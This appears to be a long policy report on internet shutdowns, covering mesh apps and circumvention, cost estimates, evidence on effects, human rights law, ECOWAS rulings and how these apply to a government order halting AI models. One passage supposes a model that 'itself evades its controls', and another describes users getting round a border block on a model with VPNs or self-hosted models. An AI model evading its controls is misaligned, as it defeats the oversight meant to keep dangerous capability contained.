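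In *Amigo*, Inyangson, Radway and colleagues (2025) tested how well mesh messaging might work at a protest. They simulated 100 phones, each with a range of 10 metres and sending one message a minute to a group chat of 25 people. They took the crowd's movements from a guide that Hong Kong protesters wrote in 2019. In the simplest method, flooding, phones copy every message to every phone they meet. The researchers' own system, also called Amigo, sorts phones into local groups whose leaders pass messages on. The table shows the share of messages that arrived.

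| Type of protest | Flooding | Amigo |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering in one place | 100% | 100% |
| Human chain | 100% | 99.9% |
| March | 87% | 73% |
| Building a barricade | 27% | 2.5% |
| Facing a police line | 3% | 0.6% |

Both methods failed when people spread out, often to ten metres or more apart. Protesters facing a police line would lose contact when they most needed warnings.

Very dense crowds have the opposite problem, because they could put 1,600 phones within range of each other instead of 100, and the signals would constantly collide. Hong Kong protesters had this problem with the app Bridgefy, which could not handle so many users. In the simulated gathering, flooding took about 417 million transmissions and Amigo about 13 million.

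Researchers are still improving these systems. Schmidheiser and Radenkovic (2026), in *Distributed Intelligent Ad Hoc Routing Agents for Communication at Protests*, adapted Amigo's method so that phones learn which others are well connected and avoid the congested ones. Messages arrived about as often or more often, and passed through fewer phones. They also point out that with Anix, a system for spreading messages across a large area, a message may take almost a day to reach 90% of users. That is fast enough for news but too slow to warn people that police are approaching.

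Separate radios can reach much further than phones alone. Khamaisi, Kamer and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Technical Capability and User Accessibility*, tested ten small long-range radios in Zürich, some of which relayed messages for others. Over distances of up to about 1.2 km, 92% of messages arrived. Phone-to-phone apps reach less than 100 metres per hop. But people would have to buy the radios before a shutdown, and the Zürich test didn't include jamming.

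Mesh apps can also expose their users. Bridgefy's developers claimed more than 6.5 million downloads, many from places with clashes between protesters and the state. Albrecht, Blasco and colleagues found in *Mesh Messaging in Large-scale Protests* (2021) that an attacker could track Bridgefy's users, and that the app neither kept messages confidential nor verified who had sent them. Police could have used these flaws to identify protesters or to send false instructions in an organiser's name. Bridgefy then adopted the messaging app Signal's encryption protocol, but Albrecht, Eikenberg and Paterson found in *Breaking Bridgefy, again* that most of the old flaws remained and that there was a new way to read private messages. An update in August 2021 stopped the new attack.

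Security researchers found serious flaws in Bitchat within weeks of its release, and its developers have since updated it. Noghteha's code is secret, so outsiders cannot easily check it. Briar, a more cautious app, sends messages only over direct connections, according to *FoSAM* (2026), but this means strangers' phones cannot relay them.

Governments may learn to block mesh apps as well. A task force in Uganda said it had blocked Bitchat's Bluetooth connections around the January 2026 election, but it gave no technical details and nobody has confirmed the claim.

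### Who stays offline

Poor people are the most likely to stay offline, because the ways of getting online that still work during a blackout are the most expensive. On Annobón, which has been offline since 2024, almost no one except the wealthy can afford satellite internet. Other residents must cross a border to get online. Governments can also give connections to people they favour. A pilot scheme at Tehran's chamber of commerce offered international access to applicants who proved their identity in person, registered a fixed internet address and signed a pledge not to misuse it.

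Rural areas are usually worse off too. Mesh apps need many users close together, and a village may have no alternative if its only Starlink café closes. But jamming seems to have been worse in Tehran than in Iran's border towns, so a villager with a dish may have a better connection than someone in the capital.

Skill matters most with VPNs, because people have to know which ones still work and, ideally, install them before a block begins. An activist in Venezuela told Access Now about having VPNs, data backups, spare batteries and walkie-talkies ready, but still felt that no one could be fully prepared.

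### Why a leaky shutdown can still work

A shutdown can achieve its purpose even if some people get around it. To keep a crowd from gathering, a government only has to cut off most of the people who might come. An organiser with a Starlink dish can post a call to protest, but few people nearby will see it. Those who do get online also risk arrest for having a banned app or a dish.

Evasion is a bigger problem for a government that wants to hide what it is doing, since a single video can spread worldwide. During Tanzania's five-day blackout in October 2025, activists published recordings of the crackdown in small batches, but the blackout kept them from sharing the recordings widely while the violence continued.

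Shutdowns work worst against small, well-funded groups, such as the scam centres near the Thai border.

### Evading an AI halt order

None of these tools can restore a hosted model after its provider has switched it off. A VPN or satellite link can still carry a request to the provider's servers, but the servers will not respond. If a government can only block the model at its own borders, users can get around the block as they would any other, by using a VPN to appear to be in another country. The provider could make this harder by checking where customers' phone numbers and bank cards come from, but it may not want to help.

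A border block might still be enough if the government wants to reduce general use of the model, because many people will not bother with a VPN. It would do much less to stop a few skilled people who want to use the model for cyberattacks, since they are the most likely to know how to get around it. An order to the provider would stop them from using that hosted model, but they could switch to another company's model or download one and run it themselves.

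## What shutdowns cost and whether they work

Estimates of the annual global cost of internet shutdowns range from about $83 million to nearly $20 billion, mainly because the underlying models calculate very different losses for a day offline. There is less research on whether shutdowns achieve their aims, and the results are hard to interpret because governments tend to cut off the internet where they already expect trouble.

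### The Brookings formula

Most published totals for the cost of shutdowns use some version of the formula in West's Brookings report, *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year* (2016). West multiplies a country's GDP by the share that comes from the internet economy and by the fraction of the year the shutdown lasted. For a regional shutdown, West also multiplies by the share of the population living in the affected region, and for a mobile shutdown, by the share of people with a mobile subscription. Finally, West adds knock-on losses in the rest of the economy.

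One of West's examples is an imaginary shutdown of the whole United States for a week:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| US GDP for a year | $18.438 trillion |
| Internet sector's share (6%) | $1.106 trillion |
| One week of that (7/365) | $21.2 billion |
| Knock-on losses (1.54 times as much) | $32.7 billion |
| Total | $53.9 billion |

West's own total is $54.1 billion, and the small difference is probably rounding. The calculation is right only if the internet sector stops completely, every week of the year is worth the same, and nobody makes up the lost business later. But someone who can't order shoes on Tuesday may well order them the following week. The knock-on figure is even less reliable. It comes from 2009 research that found each internet job supported about 1.54 jobs elsewhere. West applies this ratio to output, which assumes that all those other workers stop producing anything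 on the day the internet goes down.

West calls the results conservative because they leave out lost taxes, lower productivity and damage to investors' confidence. The results could also be too high, especially for blocks on single services. West bases the cost of these blocks on an estimate that free services such as Google, Facebook and Wikipedia added 0.23% to US GDP in 2013. That estimate predates chatbots, so it is of little use for judging the cost of losing an AI service. The formula applies the same rate to every national app block, however much people lose. Morocco blocked only internet calls in 2016, but West put the cost of 182 days at $320 million, as if Moroccans had lost all the free services. National app blocks account for $1.04 billion of the $2.4 billion total, more than any other type.

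Deloitte produced similar estimates for Facebook. It adjusted for a country's connectivity because e-commerce makes up as much as 5.7% of GDP in developed countries but at most 2.3% in poorly connected ones. The monitoring organisation NetBlocks later put the Brookings formula into an online calculator, the Cost of Shutdown Tool (COST). For sub-Saharan Africa, COST uses a separate model that accounts for informal business such as street trading.

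### The Internet Society's model

*Net Loss*, a study by Internet Society researchers (Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem, 2024), estimated the economic losses from shutdowns using data from 92 countries. A riot can close shops and also prompt the government to cut off the internet, so simply comparing GDP with and without a shutdown could attribute the riot's damage to the shutdown. The researchers therefore first predicted shutdowns from conflict, elections, earlier shutdowns and experts' ratings of each government's ability to cut off access. They then estimated how GDP varied with the predicted shutdowns, controlling for inflation, education, urbanisation and the age of the population.

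The method works only if something in its first stage makes shutdowns more likely but doesn't otherwise affect the economy. Tagat and colleagues suggest elections, citing a study of OECD countries, most of them rich, that found no link between elections and growth. The countries in their own data that had shutdowns were much poorer, with an average income per person of about $7,500, compared with $23,300 elsewhere. An election in a poor and unstable country could easily disrupt business even if the internet stays on. The researchers warn that their estimates are not causal, and when they allowed for Covid, the link between shutdowns and GDP was no longer statistically significant.

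An online calculator called NetLoss now uses the model. Internet Society (2025) gives the example of a ten-day total shutdown in India in 2021. India's GDP, adjusted for its lower prices, was about $10.2 trillion, or $27.9 billion a day. The calculator takes 0.085% of ten days' output and multiplies it by 35%, the assumed share of that year's shutdowns that were national or regional rather than blocks on a service. The result is $83.1 million.

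The 35% is hard to justify, because the cost of losing the internet shouldn't depend on how many service blocks there were that year. The resulting estimate of $8.3 million a day is also implausibly low for a country of 1.4 billion people, at less than one US cent per person.

A day offline costs 14% of that day's output using West's figures for India, but 0.03% in the NetLoss example. Tagat and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared an earlier version of their model with COST. Their model estimated that a day's shutdown in India costs $67.9 million, while COST's estimate was 21 times as high, at $1.43 billion. But a table in their paper's appendix gives about $8 billion for an extra day in India, so the model's own results are also very uncertain.

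### Why the two totals differ so much

In September 2026 Vodafone said that shutdowns in 2025 cost nearly $20 billion globally and affected about 800 million people, citing "modelling of major shutdown events" for the cost. These figures, and Vodafone's figures for the rise in hours offline, match those in Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, published in January 2026. Vodafone's cost figure therefore appears to come from Top10VPN, a VPN review website, which calculated it with COST.

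The Internet Society's tracker showed a very different total in early 2026:

| | Top10VPN | Internet Society tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | $19.7 billion in 2025 | $82.9 million over the previous 12 months |
| Shutdowns counted | 212 in 28 countries | 96 in 14 countries since January 2025 |
| Hours offline | 120,095 | 23,450 since January 2025 |
| Cost per hour | About $164,000 | About $3,500 |

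Top10VPN's total is nearly 240 times as large. Most of the gap comes from its cost per hour, which is more than 45 times as high. Top10VPN also counts about five times as many hours, partly because it counts overlapping restrictions separately, so one country can have more hours of shutdown than there are in a year.

Russia accounts for $11.9 billion of Top10VPN's total. Of this, $3.73 billion comes from a single measure that let only about the first 16 kilobytes load from many Western websites. The connection still technically worked, but most modern sites were unusable. Top10VPN counted this as a platform outage and describes the cost as a "high-level approximation". Classifying this measure differently could have changed the world total by nearly a fifth.

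The yearly trend also depends on the counting rules. Top10VPN stops counting a social media block after 365 days because it assumes people have moved to other services. Its estimate of the worldwide cost fell from $24.6 billion in 2022 to $9.1 billion in 2023, at least partly because Russia's blocks on social networks, though still in place, had passed that limit.

Averaging the two totals would be a mistake, because NetLoss almost certainly underestimates the cost of a blackout and COST probably overestimates the cost of many platform blocks. A survey of businesses is more informative about whether the losses are real. In a World Bank survey in Myanmar, cited by Tagat and colleagues, more than a third of companies said limited internet access had severely constrained their work. The World Bank also put Myanmar's losses in 2021 at nearly $2.8 billion. Top10VPN has the same figure, so the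 two estimates may not be independent.

Vodafone also has an interest in the result, because it cannot sell data to customers it has cut off. Top10VPN's readers are looking for VPNs, which people want most when a government blocks something, and Facebook didn't want governments to block its services. Each company benefits from a high estimate. That doesn't make the estimates wrong, but someone with no stake in the result needs to check the assumptions.

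### Harms that GDP leaves out

Shutdowns can delay emergency help, a harm that barely affects GDP. In March 2015, Pakistan's authorities ordered mobile operators to shut down their networks within 5 km of a military parade near Islamabad, an area that West notes included a major hospital and an airport. In 2019, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck Jammu and Kashmir a month after a blackout began there. According to the legal non-profit ICNL, people in the affected areas could not reach basic disaster services, and relatives elsewhere could not contact them.

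DEF's *Kept in the Dark* (2018), a study of the social impact of India's shutdowns, lists ambulances, medical services, banks and taxis among the services they disrupt. Human Rights Watch's *India* reports that shutdowns do the most harm to poor people who depend on government programmes for food and income. India's government has moved much of daily life online, so its shutdowns can cut people off from the support it provides. The cost formulas put almost no value on this loss, because a family living on food rations contributes very little to GDP.

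The damage to schooling depends heavily on how long a shutdown lasts. Egyptian students could not complete online assignments during the five-day shutdown of 2011, but they could presumably catch up. Catching up would be much harder after years offline, as on Annobón. Aid work may also stop in places with no other connection, such as the refugee camps in Chad.

Vodafone argues that shutdowns also weaken cyber defence, because security teams find it harder to monitor networks. This is plausible, since many security teams work remotely and computers need a connection to download security updates. Top10VPN adds that blocks drive people to unsafe VPNs, which may expose their data.

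Most of this evidence comes from individual cases and testimony. It shows that shutdowns interfere with emergency care and government support, but not how many people have died or gone without treatment as a result.

### Do shutdowns reduce violence?

*Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019), a statistical analysis of protests across India, found that shutdowns were associated with increases in violent protest much more than with increases in peaceful protest. Governments often defend shutdowns during unrest by saying that they prevent violence, but this evidence suggests the opposite for India. Rydzak's explanation is that people who can't communicate may turn to violence because a riot takes much less coordination than a peaceful march. Shutdowns had weak effects on both organised and leaderless protests. When the state used violence during a shutdown, non-violent protest increased.

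The best-known argument that shutdowns backfire concerns Egypt. The government cut off the internet and mobile phones in the early hours of 28 January 2011, after three days of protests. In *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, Hassanpour (2017) proposes a "dispersion hypothesis" that the cut scattered the protests instead of ending them. According to CBS News, so many protests broke out far from Tahrir Square, the centre of the uprising in Cairo, that the government sent in the army. Hassanpour's explanation, quoted by Poynter (2011), is that the shutdown affected people who had taken no interest in the unrest, brought people into the streets to talk face to face, and forced protesters to find new ways to communicate, which decentralised the revolt.

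Hassanpour supports this with a mathematical model, which Slee (2011) summarises. Each person in a network joins the protest once enough of their contacts have joined, and a few people will protest whatever the others do. Suppose someone will go out if half of their contacts do. Online they follow 20 people, two of whom are protesting, so they stay at home. When the internet goes down, they see only their four neighbours, two of whom are in the street, so they join them. But someone else, whose online friends across town were all protesting, may now stay at home because their neighbours have. In the model, a shutdown can therefore either shrink or spread a protest, so data are needed to tell which happened.

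The Egyptian data cannot show whether the shutdown caused the protests to spread across the city. Activists had already called for large marches after midday prayers on Friday 28 January, so the protests might have spread that day even with the internet on.

Anita Gohdes compared daily records of killings by Syrian government forces with the dates of the government's network blackouts during the civil war. In an article for Good Authority, she reports that the government killed significantly more people during blackouts, especially where its forces were fighting the opposition directly. To test whether the blackouts were meant to hide atrocities, she estimated how many deaths had gone unrecorded, and found no sign that under-reporting was higher during blackouts. She concluded that the blackouts were more likely part of military operations.

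According to the Hertie School's *the connection between internet accessibility and state violence*, her later research found that the Syrian government chose its victims more selectively where it allowed more internet access and killed more indiscriminately where it restricted access. Gohdes suggests that a government with good surveillance can use an open network to find its enemies. The Syrian blackouts may therefore have helped the army, but they don't support the claim that shutdowns protect the public.

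### The problem of cause and effect

Officials usually order a shutdown because they expect violence, so shutdowns can prevent riots and still be associated with more of them. Suppose 100 tense districts would have 40 riots with the internet on, and shutting it off prevents a quarter of them, leaving 30. If another 100 districts are calm, stay online and have five riots, a researcher will find six times as many riots where the internet was off.

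This problem affects both Rydzak's results and Gohdes's. In Syria, fighting was already significantly heavier on the day before a blackout, according to Wilson Quarterly's *War in the age of the smartphone*. *Disconnecting Dissent*, a later paper on whether shutdowns reduce unrest, describes both sets of findings as correlations. The findings are good evidence that violence often continues during a shutdown, but much weaker evidence that the shutdown makes it worse.

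Case studies have a similar limit. Indian farmers protested from September 2020 to November 2021 and won the repeal of three farm laws, despite shutdowns and other police measures. *Digital Barricades and Blackouts* (Madapathi, 2024) draws on interviews with participants. A determined movement can evidently survive shutdowns, but nobody knows whether the farmers would have won sooner without them.

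Vodafone's 2026 report finds little evidence that shutdowns achieve their objectives. That is a fair reading of the research, but it doesn't show that shutdowns fail. Governments are in the best position to find out whether they work. They could compare districts where police requested and got a shutdown with similar districts where officials refused. Outside researchers would need records of the refusals as well as the orders to do the same. In India, a parliamentary committee found that the government had been using shutdowns without assessing their effects, and recommended a detailed study.

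Until someone does this work, governments should have to show that shutdowns work, because shutdowns certainly harm the people who lose their connection, even if they might also help.

### Exam shutdowns

Governments that cut off the internet during school exams have an unusually clear aim, which is to stop candidates from sharing questions and answers. The practice is becoming routine in countries such as Algeria, India, Iraq and Syria, according to the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026). Each shutdown usually lasts only a few hours, but nearly everyone who loses access has nothing to do with the exam, and Top10VPN estimates that exam shutdowns cost more than $140 million in 2025.

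It should be fairly easy to find out whether exam shutdowns work. An education ministry could compare the number of leaked papers and suspiciously similar answers in years with and without them, but there seems to be no published comparison. A shutdown during the exam can't stop a paper from leaking online the night before, unless the authorities cut off the internet then too.

Exam shutdowns could also help researchers measure costs. The school calendar fixes their dates, so a riot is unlikely to have caused a fall in card payments on an exam morning. An ordinary weekday would be a reasonable comparison.

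Some governments have found less damaging ways to prevent exam cheating. In 2025 Jordan restricted only messaging apps, for up to 90 minutes at a time, on a few cell towers near exam centres. The cost was too small for Top10VPN to include. Algeria appears to have imposed no exam shutdowns that year, although Access Now's *#NoExamShutdown* (2026) reports that governments across the Middle East and North Africa still use them. If cheating in Algeria did not rise in 2025, Iraq will find it hard to explain why it needs to take the whole country offline.

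## Internet shutdowns under human rights law

Human rights law puts the burden of proof on governments that restrict communication, so the lack of evidence that shutdowns work counts against the governments that order them. The main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which more than 170 states have joined. It does not explicitly ban shutdowns, but hardly any could pass its test for restricting communication.

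### The three-part test

Article 19 of the covenant protects everyone's freedom to seek, receive and impart information across borders. Any restriction by a state must pass the three-part test: it must be provided for by law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. The permitted aims are protecting other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, and public health or morals.

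OHCHR's 2022 report sets out what each part requires. The law must be public, and precise enough for people to know what to expect. A statute that mentions only public order or national security, without saying when a shutdown is allowed, probably fails this requirement. Britain's loosely worded section 132 is open to this objection. The restriction must be the least intrusive option, must not discriminate and must leave the essence of the right intact. A state also cannot invoke national security if its own suppression of human rights made the country insecure.

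Suppose rumours on a messaging app have set off attacks on a minority in one city. The government considers either a five-day national blackout or a six-hour block on that app in that city. Either could pass the first part of the test if a detailed law permits it. Both have the legitimate aim of protecting lives.

The blackout and the six-hour block of one app differ on the third part of the test. The blackout cuts off millions of people who have nothing to do with the attacks, and stops people in the city from finding out which streets are dangerous. It is also not the least intrusive option, because the government could have blocked one app. The six-hour block stops many harmless messages, but people can still phone for help, read the news and use other apps. It might pass if the government has evidence that the rumours are spreading on this app and that removing particular accounts or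 sending more police would not be enough.

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state suspend some rights, including freedom of expression, in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The state must officially proclaim the emergency, notify the other parties to the covenant and go no further than the situation strictly requires. A government at war would therefore still have to justify how long a blackout lasted and how many people it affected.

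### A decade of condemnation

In 2015, free expression experts from the UN and three regional bodies declared that shutting down entire parts of communications systems "can never be justified under human rights law" (quoted in GroJIL's *Public International Law and Internet Shutdowns*, 2020). A year later, the UN Human Rights Council, whose members are governments, more cautiously condemned measures that intentionally disrupt access to information online "in violation of international human rights law", so a government can support that wording and still maintain that its own shutdowns are lawful.

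The council repeated its condemnation of shutdowns several times and in 2021 asked OHCHR for a study. The report concluded that blanket shutdowns can never be justified, and that blocking a single service may be justified "only in the most exceptional circumstances". It recommends that governments get prior authorisation for any shutdown, provide a way to challenge the order, keep the shutdown as narrow as possible, and announce it in advance with its legal basis, scope and duration. Advance notice might help hospitals prepare, but it might also help rioters, and there may be no time to give it when violence breaks out suddenly. The report also recommends that states not ban or criminalise VPNs.

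The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors Africa's main human rights treaty, took a stricter position than the council. In its 2019 declaration on freedom of expression, it told states not to engage in or condone any disruption of internet access for part or all of the population. The commission also passed a resolution in 2018 condemning abuses during protests in Togo, and Access Now reports that it spoke out against Tanzania's blackout in 2025 and Uganda's disruptions in January 2026. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 41 countries, issued a statement opposing the growing normalisation of shutdowns in armed conflict.

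UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, also warned about internet shutdowns in January 2026, putting the number at at least 300 over two years, according to UN Geneva's *UN warns of rising internet shutdowns as digital blackouts spread worldwide*. This figure is very cautious, since Access Now counted more than 300 in 2024 alone.

The newest document, which concerns individuals, is a policy on crimes committed or assisted by digital means. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued it on 3 December 2025, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Wilmshurst et al. (2026) write that international criminal law is technology-neutral, so a crime is the same whether someone commits it with a gun or a computer. The policy does not extend the court's jurisdiction (CADE, *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled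 crimes*), so ordering a shutdown is not in itself an international crime. But an official who cut off a town's internet access to help soldiers kill its residents could be liable for contributing to the killings.

Campaigners had pressed for this link. Access Now's *Internet and telecommunications shutdowns in the assessment of international crimes* (2024) discusses the ICC's case against Muammar Gaddafi and two others over murder and persecution in Libya from 15 February 2011, four days before the country's overnight shutdown. ARTICLE 19's *Comments on the OTP ICCs Draft Policy on Cyber Enabled Crimes* (2025) argued that shutdowns hide particular pieces of evidence and also create a climate of impunity, because reports of atrocities cannot get out.

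Rosson and Anthonio count 70 shutdowns in 2025 that coincided with grave abuses such as murder or torture, and at least 241 since 2022. A prosecutor would still have to prove in each case that the shutdown helped the perpetrators or hid their crimes. They also say the ICC has recognised the link between shutdowns and crimes against humanity, but so far only its prosecutor has done so, and the judges need not agree.

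### Which standards bind states

| Standard | Date | Does it bind states? |
|---|---|---|
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | 1966 | Yes, those that have joined |
| African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights | 1981 | Yes, those that have joined |
| ECOWAS Court judgments | From 2020 | Yes, the state that lost the case |
| UN Human Rights Council resolutions | From 2016 | No |
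| African Commission declaration | 2019 | No, but it interprets the African Charter |
| OHCHR report | 2022 | No, but it interprets the covenant |
| Freedom Online Coalition statement | 2025 | No |
| ICC prosecutor's policy | 2025 | No, it guides cases against individuals |
| UNESCO statement | 2026 | No |

The documents that rule out internet shutdowns entirely are advisory. Human rights treaties are binding, but they permit restrictions that meet a test, and a government can claim to have met it. The European Court of Human Rights' rulings on blocked websites are also binding on the states that lost.

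The binding rules also do not cover some of the worst offenders. Myanmar, which had the most shutdowns in 2025, has not joined the covenant. None of the five countries with the most shutdowns that year (Myanmar, India, Pakistan, Russia and Iran) belongs to the ICC. The court can sometimes act against non-members, as it did over Libya after the UN Security Council referred the case.

Some governments defend shutdowns by citing the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency. Articles 34 and 35 of this treaty let members stop certain communications or suspend service. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) says that states must apply these articles together with their human rights duties, and suggests that members consider revising the articles to say so.

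### The West African rulings

The Court of Justice of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) has given some of the clearest binding rulings on shutdowns. Its first such ruling concerned Togo, where protesters in 2017 demanded a two-term limit for presidents. The government shut down the internet twice that year, for days at a time, according to Media Defence's *ECOWAS Court Finds Togo Violated FoE with Internet Shutdown*. Seven organisations and a journalist sued, alleging that officials had told the two main operators to keep diplomats and government offices online while cutting off everyone else.

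Togo replied that hate speech and incitement were spreading online and that it feared a civil war. It also argued that organisations could not be victims of human rights violations. In *Amnesty International Togo and Others v. The Togolese Republic* (2020), the ECOWAS Court of Justice rejected the second argument because an organisation can also exercise freedom of expression. The court considered internet access a "derivative right" rather than a fundamental right in the strict sense. States must protect it because people need it to express themselves and receive information. A state can therefore interfere with access only under a law that specifies the grounds.

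Togo had no such law, so it lost on the first part of the test, and the court did not have to decide whether fear of civil war could ever justify a blackout. The court ordered Togo to adopt laws that met its human rights obligations and to prevent any repetition. It also awarded the eight applicants 16 million CFA francs in total, according to Newsdiaryonline's *ECOWAS Court fines Togolese Govt. 16m CFA*. That is about €24,000, or €3,000 each. A government might still conclude that it only needs to pass a broad shutdown law, and the applicants were already worried about a Togolese bill that they said would allow shutdowns at will.

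During protests in June 2025, Togo's authorities again disrupted the internet, blocking Facebook, Signal, Telegram, YouTube and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and then throttling the internet for more than two months. Media Foundation for West Africa's *Togo internet disruptions amid post-protest repression* noted that the disruptions flouted the 2020 ruling and that no official statement had explained them.

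The ruling on Senegal, in May 2025, went further. In June 2023, after the conviction of the opposition leader Ousmane Sonko set off violent protests, the interior ministry had told operators to suspend mobile internet, saying it wanted to stop "hateful and subversive messages". A second shutdown followed Sonko's arrest that July. It ran from 8 am to 2 am each day for a week, and TikTok stayed blocked for another six months, according to TechAfrica News (2024).

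Olatayo's *A Review of L'Association des Utilisateurs des Technologies de l'Information* explains that this time the court applied the whole test. Senegal's telecoms laws gave officials general powers but did not clearly authorise a shutdown. Public order was a legitimate aim in principle, but the government gave no specific examples of the dangerous messages and no analysis of the risk. It also failed to show that it had considered milder measures, such as removing unlawful posts, acting against particular accounts or limiting the restriction to the areas with unrest. Senegal argued that fixed lines had stayed up, but 97% of the country's internet users depend on mobile data.

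The court also found a violation of the right to work. One applicant, Ndiaga Gueye, was an IT consultant who needed the internet to reach clients, use his tools and deliver code. Senegal blamed his losses on the unrest, but the court held that an arbitrary shutdown had interfered with his livelihood. Gueye's claim about freedom of assembly failed for lack of evidence.

The ECOWAS Court ordered Senegal to pay 250,000 CFA francs each to Gueye and his association, and another 250,000 to Gueye for lost work, according to *ECOWAS Court Rules Senegal's 2023 Internet Shutdowns Violated Human Rights*. The total is little more than €1,100, which is too little to deter a government from ordering a shutdown. The court also ordered Senegal to avoid unlawful shutdowns, bring its laws into line with human rights law and report back on its progress.

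Toussi, writing for the African digital policy group CIPESA, notes that Senegal cut off mobile data again in February 2024, while the case was pending. Access Now recorded no shutdown there in 2025. The ruling may have helped, but Sonko's party also won power in 2024, so the opposition whose protests prompted the shutdowns was now in government.

The ECOWAS Court has no way to force a state to comply. *Togo Protest* (Bridge and Ogundipe, 2020) reports that the court's president has said enforcement depends on the political will of member states. When bloggers and rights groups sued Guinea over its 2020 shutdowns, Guinea did not defend itself and the court ruled against it by default, according to Media Defence's *ECOWAS Court condemns internet shutdown in Guinea*. Access Now recorded two more shutdowns in Guinea in 2025.

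National courts can act while a shutdown is still in force, as judges did in Zimbabwe in 2019 and Sudan in 2021 when they ordered the authorities to restore access. But higher courts in Pakistan and Indonesia overturned rulings against shutdowns, so a successful challenge may not last.

### Can a blackout ever be proportionate?

Access Now opposes every shutdown, including blocks on a single platform. The only shutdowns OHCHR rules out in every case are blanket ones. Global Network Initiative's *Network Disruptions* is slightly less strict, saying that large-scale disconnections "almost always" violate necessity and proportionality. India's Supreme Court was more permissive in *Anuradha Bhasin*, allowing even a complete shutdown if it is temporary, necessary and proportionate.

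An absolute ban has the practical advantage of leaving officials no exception to invoke. They nearly always believe, or say, that their own emergency is exceptional, and judges are reluctant to contradict them on national security while the danger lasts. According to OHCHR, governments justified 189 shutdowns by public safety and 150 by national security between 2016 and 2021. A ban also protects people who need to call for help, and there are probably more of them during the emergencies that governments cite.

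Governments answer that a rule written in peacetime cannot foresee every danger. Togo feared civil war, and Russia says that mobile networks guide enemy drones. If an attack depended on a network, and switching it off for an hour would save a city, it would be hard to insist that the network stay on. But the actual cases are very different. Russia's shutdowns also hit places without drone attacks, and Iran's wartime shutdown lasted 88 days.

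Vodafone proposed a compromise in September 2026. Its external affairs chief, Joakim Reiter, said that blanket shutdowns are "never proportionate", but the company's framework accepts narrow, time-limited restrictions as a last resort. Under the framework, a restriction should go ahead only if the government has a clear legal basis, a legitimate objective and robust evidence of a specific and credible threat, and can show that no milder measure is available and that the benefits outweigh the harm. Vodafone also wants written orders, independent oversight, regular reviews, access to the courts and public reports on whether each restriction worked.

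The last of these would help fill the gap in the evidence on effectiveness. In other respects, the framework requires less than OHCHR does. It calls for a "legitimate public policy objective", which is broader than the covenant's list of aims and could perhaps cover preventing exam cheating. It also calls for independent oversight, but doesn't specify that a court or similar body must approve the order first. Vodafone cannot enforce the framework because it depends on governments for its licences.

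OHCHR and Vodafone agree on national blackouts, but it is less clear what else counts as "blanket". Delhi's one-day shutdown of 9 October could be called narrow because of its limited area and duration, or blanket because it cut off mobile internet for everyone there, whatever they were doing. Limiting a shutdown's area and duration is therefore not enough. The government should also have to explain why it could not restrict only particular accounts or services.

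Shutdowns have kept increasing despite the condemnation. People in 100 countries have experienced at least one since Access Now began counting in 2016, the year of the first council resolution. Some of the rise may reflect better detection, and nobody knows how many shutdowns there would have been without the condemnation. Bangladesh has taken steps towards outlawing them. Outside India, governments acknowledged only a third of their protest shutdowns in 2025. A secret shutdown can hardly meet the requirement of a clear public legal basis, and it is the hardest kind to challenge because the victims must first prove that the government did it.

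### Does the test apply to an AI halt order?

An order to take one AI model offline would not be an internet shutdown as OHCHR defines it. The definition covers restrictions on connectivity and on services "necessary for interactive communications", such as social media and messaging. People do not generally use a chatbot to reach each other. If one goes offline during a riot, they can still warn their neighbours, follow the news and film the police. The rule that blanket shutdowns are never justified therefore does not extend to a halt order for one model.

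The three-part test applies more broadly than that definition. Article 19 protects seeking and receiving information through any medium, and people use AI models to look things up, translate documents and draft what they want to publish. A government that halted a model because it gave embarrassing answers about a minister would be censoring information, and would fail the test because it had no legitimate aim. The Senegal ruling also gives some support to people who use a model for work. A programmer who loses the tool that writes most of their code could argue, as Gueye did, that the order interferes with their work.

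The government's best reply is that users have substitutes. Gueye lost all mobile internet, while the programmer can switch to another company's model the same day. The academics who challenged Turkey's block on YouTube could complain to the European Court of Human Rights partly because no other site was a real replacement. But a less capable model may fail at a task that the halted one could do, and a blind user or someone who speaks a less common language may have only one model that works well for them. The argument also fails if the government halts every advanced model at once.

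Necessity may be harder to show for a model than for a network. A network operator can rarely separate rioters from everyone else in range of a tower, but the provider of a hosted model can close individual accounts, refuse certain requests or switch off one function. A government that ordered the whole model offline would have to explain why these measures would not work. But if users can easily get around every filter, or the model itself evades its controls, a complete halt may be the mildest measure that removes the danger.

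The procedural requirements would also need some adjustment for AI systems. Advance notice would let customers move their work elsewhere, but it could give attackers a few more days to use a dangerous model. Prior court approval is less important than it is for an internet blackout, because people who lose access to an AI system can still find a lawyer, organise and complain in public. Prompt review afterwards would therefore help them more than it helps people who are offline.

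Users abroad would have the weakest position. An order to a model's provider can cut off users everywhere, but under the covenant a state owes its duties to people within its territory and jurisdiction. A translator in Dakar who lost a model because of an order in Washington could not sue Senegal, and would have little chance of using the covenant in an American court. The United States joined the covenant in 1992 with a declaration that its courts could not apply Article 19 directly, so even Americans would have to rely on domestic law.

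## The June 2026 US order that took two AI models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic, which makes both models, switched them off for everyone. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, but Fable 5, the public version, did not return until 1 July.

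### Three days on the market

Anthropic released both models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, to defend their own systems. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests.

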